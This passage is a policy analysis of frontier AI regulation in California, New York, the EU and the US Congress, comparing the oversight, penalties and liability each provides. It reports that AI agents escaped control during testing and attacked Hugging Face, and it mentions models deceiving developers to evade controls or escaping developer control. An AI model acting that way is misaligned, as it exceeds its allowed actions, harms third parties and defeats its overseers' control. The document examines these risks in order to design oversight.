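| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | A state office reads reports; outside review is optional | A state office reads reports; outside review is optional | The Commission and its experts; evaluators the developer chooses, with exceptions |
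| With what access? | What the developer sends, with redactions allowed in published documents | The same, plus any reports the office requires by rule | Documents, the model and its source code, if the Commission asks |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody | Nobody on safety grounds | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model but does not approve it in advance |
| What does lying cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
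| Who pays for harm? | The developer, if the victim wins under ordinary law | The developer, if the victim wins under ordinary law | The manufacturer, for individuals' losses under the new directive |

Other states are following California. In May, the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring yearly audits, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the state has enacted a frontier AI law.

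### Maximum fines and a $400 million gain

Suppose the company in the earlier example releases its model early and commits three violations: it breaks its own framework, misleads the public about the risk and fails to send officials a required summary. Suppose also that its yearly revenue is $20 billion and that the authorities are certain to impose the maximum fine. For simplicity, the table shows the EU's limit as a single fine for the whole release.

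| Law | Maximum penalty | What remains of the $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $3 million | $397 million |
| California, with the earlier limit of $10 million | $30 million | $370 million |
| New York, as amended | $7 million | $393 million |
| New York, with the original limits | $70 million | $330 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | A loss of $200 million |

Neither state's penalties would stop this release, even at their levels before legislators cut them. California would have to prove more than 400 violations to take away the whole gain. If the $400 million came from releasing two months early, each day would be worth about $6.7 million, so California's maximum penalty for one violation would be less than the gain from four hours.

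The EU's maximum fine could deter a company, but only if the company expects to pay it. With a $600 million fine, the release is still profitable if the chance of being fined is below two in three. For a company with less than about $13.3 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be smaller than the gain, even if the company were certain to be fined. A company might fear losing European sales more than the fine, because the Commission can withdraw the model.

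The state penalties are better suited to cases where a developer has less to gain by breaking the law. A developer that can finish its safety report on time by assigning two more people to it has little reason to risk a $1 million penalty. Google and xAI might have published their 2025 reports sooner under SB 53, which requires the report by the day a model is released.

### When a company breaks or rewrites its own framework

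SB 53 and the RAISE Act both penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is a real gain against a company that makes promises it doesn't mean to keep, but the company still writes the framework it has to follow.

Suppose a developer's framework sets a limit of 15% on how often a model may evade a restriction, and the next model scores 17.3%. The developer could hold the release, break the framework and risk a penalty, or raise the limit to 30% and release the model lawfully. California and New York would both require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither requires anyone's approval. A calculating company would raise the limit to avoid both the delay and the penalty, and staff who had come to see the old limit as unrealistic would raise it sincerely.

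Vague wording in a framework can also let a developer avoid its commitments. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. An outsider could not tell whether such ambiguity was an honest drafting error or a deliberate loophole.

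The duty to publish changes still lets an outsider compare the versions and see that a limit has doubled. But the state laws don't require developers to publish old test scores in the same form, so the outsider may not learn whether the models also got worse.

The EU's rules are less vulnerable to this problem. Developers that sign the Code also write and revise their own frameworks, but the Commission enforces the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. It can reject a framework that has become too lenient if its staff or experts recognize the change.

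### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws older than SB 53. The state alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 leaves such laws in place.

The suit centres on the Hugging Face attack, which the state says involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI, when questioned, told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

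California's allegations against OpenAI mostly describe calculated rule-breaking. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. People who had come to see such incidents as normal might well reply this way, but so might any defendant whose competitors had similar trouble.

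The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so the court would have to find 80,000 violations by each to reach $400 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Unlike SB 53's penalties, that amount would rise with the company's gain. But a company with a 50% chance of losing its $400 million gain would still expect to keep $200 million on average.

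The court orders that the state seeks could do more about a normalized risk. A judge might require OpenAI to send every monitoring alert to people outside the testing team. Such an order would resemble the consent decrees Christopher Stone proposed. It would help even if nobody at the company had known anything was wrong.

### Disclosure as a deliberate first step

Legislators in California and New York mostly assumed that developers understand the risks but might not report them honestly. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks but that some companies' reporting is inconsistent or insufficient. Penalties for failing to report, making false statements and breaking promises therefore suit developers who knowingly break rules better than developers who have come to see the risks as normal. But the penalties are too small to deter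 a company that weighs them against the value of a major release.

The EU's rules address both explanations for risky releases. Large fines and the power to withdraw a model could influence a company that calculates whether a risky release is worthwhile, while outside evaluators and the Commission's own tests could reveal risks that staff no longer notice. The rules' weakest point is that developers themselves decide, at least at first, whether an exception to outside evaluation applies. Under the Product Liability Directive, victims don't have to show which explanation is true.

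SB 53's defenders say it was meant to be only a partial remedy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen co-writers, says legislators who act too soon may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that later laws can use. The report calls the act a critical first step and says California still needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI.

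This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, since a legislature that set a required test score in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong test. It is less convincing about verification, because the state can check a company's claims only against the company's own documents unless it opens an investigation or an employee comes forward. There will also be the least evidence about harmless anomalies that could reveal a risk that people have come to treat as normal. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents starting in 2027, but the first need not include the Hugging Face attack because it did not count as a critical safety incident.

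## What the White House accord and the bills before Congress assume

California's and New York's laws mostly make developers describe what they are doing. The federal government has intervened more directly, though without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 it used export controls to make a company withdraw two AI models, and in September it persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. By early December, Congress had several bills before it that would go much further but had passed none.

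### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each company committed to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, adopt technical safety controls, and have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

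The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee.

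These commitments suit a company that wants to be safe but whose staff may have stopped noticing a danger, especially if the auditor reports directly to the board committee.

But the dates leave open most of what makes an audit useful. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit that won't be finished until after its next two models are on sale. The dates also don't determine what the auditor may see or who will read the findings. Because the January standards are internal, each company sets its own minimum. A team that has come to accept a risk would probably write a standard that its current models already meet.

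The accord would do very little to deter a company that weighs the gain from a risky release against the penalty. The pledges are voluntary and carry no penalty, so in the example of the early release worth $400 million, a company that ignored its auditor would keep the whole gain. It might still be held liable for breaking a public promise, since California is already suing OpenAI over safety claims that the state considers deceptive.

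### Government access before release

Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July.

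OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in a similar way. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress thinks this made government approval a formal part of releasing a frontier model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also calls the arrangement licensing in practice.

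Export controls are an awkward tool for preventing risky AI releases. They restrict who abroad may receive a technology, and they can also cover foreign citizens inside the United States. A public chatbot has many foreign users, so a company that must keep them out may have to withdraw the model altogether. But the law is meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, and it gives officials no standard for deciding whether a model is safe for Americans.

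In June, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department which criteria it had applied and how much evidence it had needed, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, five Democratic senators complained that oversight was unpredictable and standards were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). In their letter, they asked which officials make these decisions, under what legal authority, and whether independent experts could take part (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

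The arrangement's one great strength is that it doesn't depend on why a company took a risk. Officials who test a model before release can block it whether the managers are lying or honestly mistaken, and the public is not exposed to it while the officials decide.

Secrecy wastes much of this advantage. The paper mills that responded to fines had a numerical limit to stay under, while an AI developer that doesn't know the government's standard can't plan to meet it. Staff who have stopped noticing a danger would learn from an unexplained order that somebody objected, but not which test result was the reason. The officials' standards could also drift, and nobody outside the government would be able to tell if they approved a model in December that they would have blocked in June.

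### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required outside review for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The reviewers would be private "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. They would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

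Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a critical safety incident under the draft did not have to involve actual harm. The draft would therefore have covered some near misses that California's SB 53 does not. But it left out the only kind that SB 53 covers, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's core into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the bill's main duties. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.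 The very largest would have to undergo independent verification.

The July bill, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains, would have outside verifiers judge whether a developer's safety measures were adequate and outside auditors certify whether the developer had met its obligations. The distinction matters when a risk has become normalized. At NASA before the Challenger launch, an auditor would have found that staff had followed most procedures. A verifier would have had to ask whether a joint that kept eroding was good enough to fly.

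*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post that welcomes the bill, highlights three more features. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, an event could count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would check every year whether the outside reviewers were independent. The yearly check would fill a gap, because nobody regularly examines AI evaluators now.

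For companies that calculate, the July bill had a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. In the $400 million example, the company gains by releasing its model 60 days early and commits three violations. If each violation lasts for the whole 60 days and the courts impose the maximum, the company pays

*3 × 60 × $1 million = $180 million*

California's SB 53 would cost the same company at most $3 million. The federal bill's penalty is larger, but the company would still keep $220 million, and it would have to commit seven such violations at once before the penalties exceeded the gain. The bill's emergency powers are the stronger deterrent. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, so a manager who planned to profit from an early release might have that release stopped.

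An office needs enough staff to use those powers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the July bill gives the new office too little funding and hiring power. A regulator without its own experts would have to accept the verifiers' view of a danger, as NASA's senior reviewers accepted the work group's.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The omission would matter most at a company that hides training runs, since a verifier can't examine a run it doesn't know about, and an employee may be the only person able to report it.

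Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking. The revised bill keeps the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers would then have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. If they compare each developer with the others, they will approve a risk that the whole industry has come to accept.

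More than a dozen groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, had warned against leaving standards to the industry. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked Congress to have the government set mandatory standards and to require independent audits. Their reasons fit both explanations of a risky release. They said that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that recent incidents showed models needed more examination before deployment.

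### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on private verification organizations for testing.

A licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so a gap in the evidence delays the release. If a regulator can only block dangerous models, a release goes ahead unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous. Engineers faced the same burden of proof during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight.

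In the $400 million example, holding the release is worthwhile if there is more than a 40% chance that the danger is real. A regulator that put the chance at 45% should therefore make the company wait. But if it could block only models it had shown were more likely than not to be dangerous, it would have to allow the release.

A licence is therefore the better protection against an honest mistake, provided the people who grant it have their own evidence. It also removes the profit from a deliberate early release. But it can't stop a company from tailoring a model to the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, and customers may trust an approved model more than they should.

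### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or sold them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

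In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. She wants penalties so that safety "never depends on a company’s promise". Maloy stresses that companies should show they have done their homework and that the bill brings in outsiders to check it. Jacobs's reasoning applies to a company that might break its word, while Maloy's also applies to one that did the work but made mistakes.

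Government evaluators inside the company would resemble the resident inspectors that Christopher Stone proposed. Like other long-term evaluators, they would need to rotate. Tests before internal use might have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out.

The draft is also the first of these bills to address the speed of development. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A speed limit would give reviewers more time to study one model before the next arrives, though it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. It would also ease some of the pressure on a company that wants to be careful but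 fears a faster rival, which neither an audit nor a fine can do.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is timing, because the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately but most other measures would start only after 18 months. OpenAI's GPT-4o update and its agents' attack on Hugging Face were less than 15 months apart, a shorter period than this delay. During those 18 months, a regulator with emergency powers but no evaluators would have to rely on what companies told it.

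None of the three bills is close to becoming law, and only SAFE has a sponsor from each party. Any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Private verifiers or government testers

FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to private organizations, while SAFE would have the government do it. The *Washington Examiner* article defends private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Andrew Freedman makes a related argument in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI but a competitive market of verifiers can. Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it, so Fathom may have a stake in such a market.

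A federal plan published by OpenAI also assumes that private assessors will appear. In its critique of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than private assessors could. The institute adds that any approval requirement will bind developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

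The staffing needed is manageable. If five developers each released ten models a year, and each model took six people one month to assess, CAISI would need 25 full-time evaluators. Few people have the skills, and AI companies pay them well, but 25 people is a small office by federal standards.

Competition between verifiers could improve their tests, but if developers choose and pay the verifiers, it could also make the tests lenient, as it did among pollution auditors in Gujarat. Government testers avoid that conflict of interest but have others. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead, for example, may not welcome bad news about their models. Having officials repeat a random sample of the private verifiers' tests would guard against both problems better than either arrangement alone.

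### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

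Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than FRONTIER. He argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now, and that it seems to put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety. *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, from Tom's Hardware, says the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model.

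Anthropic confirmed the draft. A spokesperson said it reflects policies the company has advocated openly since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A high threshold would also serve the reasonable purpose of stopping officials from blocking models for political reasons or on criteria they won't disclose, which members of Congress feared had happened to Anthropic in June.

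The test's weak point is the word "imminent". The early release in the running example could do $100 billion of harm, far above the threshold, but the chance of that is only 1 in 100. A developer could argue that no catastrophe is imminent, and staff who had come to see the risk as normal would sincerely agree. The test works best for a danger that everyone can already see. When a danger has grown gradually over several models, a regulator would do better with the power to act once the evidence of safety has become too weak.

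### The five questions applied to federal proposals

The table compares the accord, current federal practice and two of the bills on five questions. The FRONTIER penalty is from the July version.

| Question | White House accord | Federal practice since June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | An auditor the company hires | Federal officials | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Government evaluators inside the company |
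| With what access? | Whatever the company allows | The model, up to 30 days before release | Includes reports on the risks of internal use | Tests before internal or external use |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |
| What does lying or ignoring a finding cost? | No penalty | Possibly the release | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Civil penalties, and possibly the release |
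| Who pays for harm? | The developer, if the victim wins under ordinary law | The developer, if the victim wins under ordinary law | The developer, if the victim wins under ordinary law | The developer, for its models' unintended actions against others |

The accord relies most heavily on the companies' good faith. Both bills would work against either kind of failure, but FRONTIER depends more than MONITOR on what developers report and how strict the verifiers are. MONITOR would create the firmest power to stop a release, because nobody could release an advanced model without approval.

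### Bills that make developers pay for harm

Other proposals concentrate on liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people and attorneys general could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning. Trahan has drafted a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, and Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have a bill on hacking by AI agents. The Future of Life Institute has written model bills for the states, one of which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

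These proposals assume that a company will behave differently if it expects to pay for harm. They suit known dangers with identifiable victims, such as a chatbot that harms a teenager. They are less suited to a catastrophe, where the damages could exceed what a company can pay. And if staff sincerely think a model is safe, liability can change the company's decision only through directors or insurers who doubt them.

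Hacking by AI agents shows why the required state of mind matters. The main American computer crime law generally punishes only intentional or knowing break-ins. A developer whose agent leaves a test environment and breaks into someone else's server can usually say it didn't intend that. A new law with the same requirement would reach only companies that knew what their agents would do, while one that made developers pay for any break-in by their agents would also reach companies that had stopped worrying about the risk.

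The SAFE draft takes the second course, since it would make developers liable for actions they did not intend. Besides compensating victims, this could give directors an early warning. Suppose a company pays three small claims for its agents' intrusions in one year and 12 the next. Staff may have a good explanation for each claim, but the finance department will notice the increase.

Liability is also the vaguest part of the industry's proposals. OpenAI's federal plan accepts that developers should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the plan states this only as a single principle, although liability is what would give the plan's other obligations consequences.

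### The dispute over overriding state law

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law on the same subject. The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper thought the act could displace three states' existing frontier AI laws.

Technology companies want a single national standard because they would otherwise have to follow rules that differ from state to state. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that supporters of FRONTIER made the same argument in July. The complaint has some basis, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting the same incident.

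State officials have opposed preemption from the start. In May 2025, when the House was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, 40 attorneys general from both parties told Congress that the ban would remove existing protections and put nothing in their place. Some conservatives agree. Chip Roy, a Republican representative from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

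Safety groups objected to the terms of the exchange. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said in an article carried by ArcaMax that he liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought preemption would make it do more harm than good.

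The July version of FRONTIER was a partial concession. It would have blocked new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". AVERI, the auditing institute, still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, a state's reporting requirement could end months before the federal government was able to receive reports.

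In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic's draft would also have preempted some state laws. By December the position had changed, and none of FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would override stronger state laws. Maloy said SAFE leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

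Keeping the states involved helps under both explanations of a risky release. Federal officials can come to accept a danger too, as the Federal Aviation Administration did after the first 737 MAX crash, and a state office that reads the same reports may not. More enforcers also make concealment less attractive. If one regulator has a 20% chance of exposing a deception, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter the company in the $400 million example. With three such regulators working independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 49%, and the penalty needed falls to about $820 million.

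In practice the regulators would not be fully independent, because they would all start from the company's own reports. Congress could keep most of the benefit and reduce the paperwork by having developers file one report that every regulator receives. The July version of FRONTIER took a step in that direction by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports and enforce the penalties.

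### Whether audit rules favour large companies

Several of the largest developers have asked for regulation. Schiff welcomed these requests in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) and described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions. But when leading companies ask for a rule, their smaller competitors have reason to wonder whether it will hurt small companies more than large ones.

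An audit costs roughly the same for developers of any size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough one costs $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, 0.2% for one that earns $500 million and 2% for one that earns $50 million. Large companies can also keep permanent staff to deal with auditors, and they may book up the few hundred people worldwide who do this work full-time.

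The bills mostly address this worry with exemptions. The Great American AI Act draft limited audits to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the July version of FRONTIER limited independent verification to the very largest companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican who co-sponsored FRONTIER, said the bill recognizes that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

Exempting small companies is fair to them but leaves a gap, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer with little income and a very capable model would escape the audit, and would also be the company that liability deters least. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover such a company, and an industry-wide levy proportional to revenue could pay for its audit.
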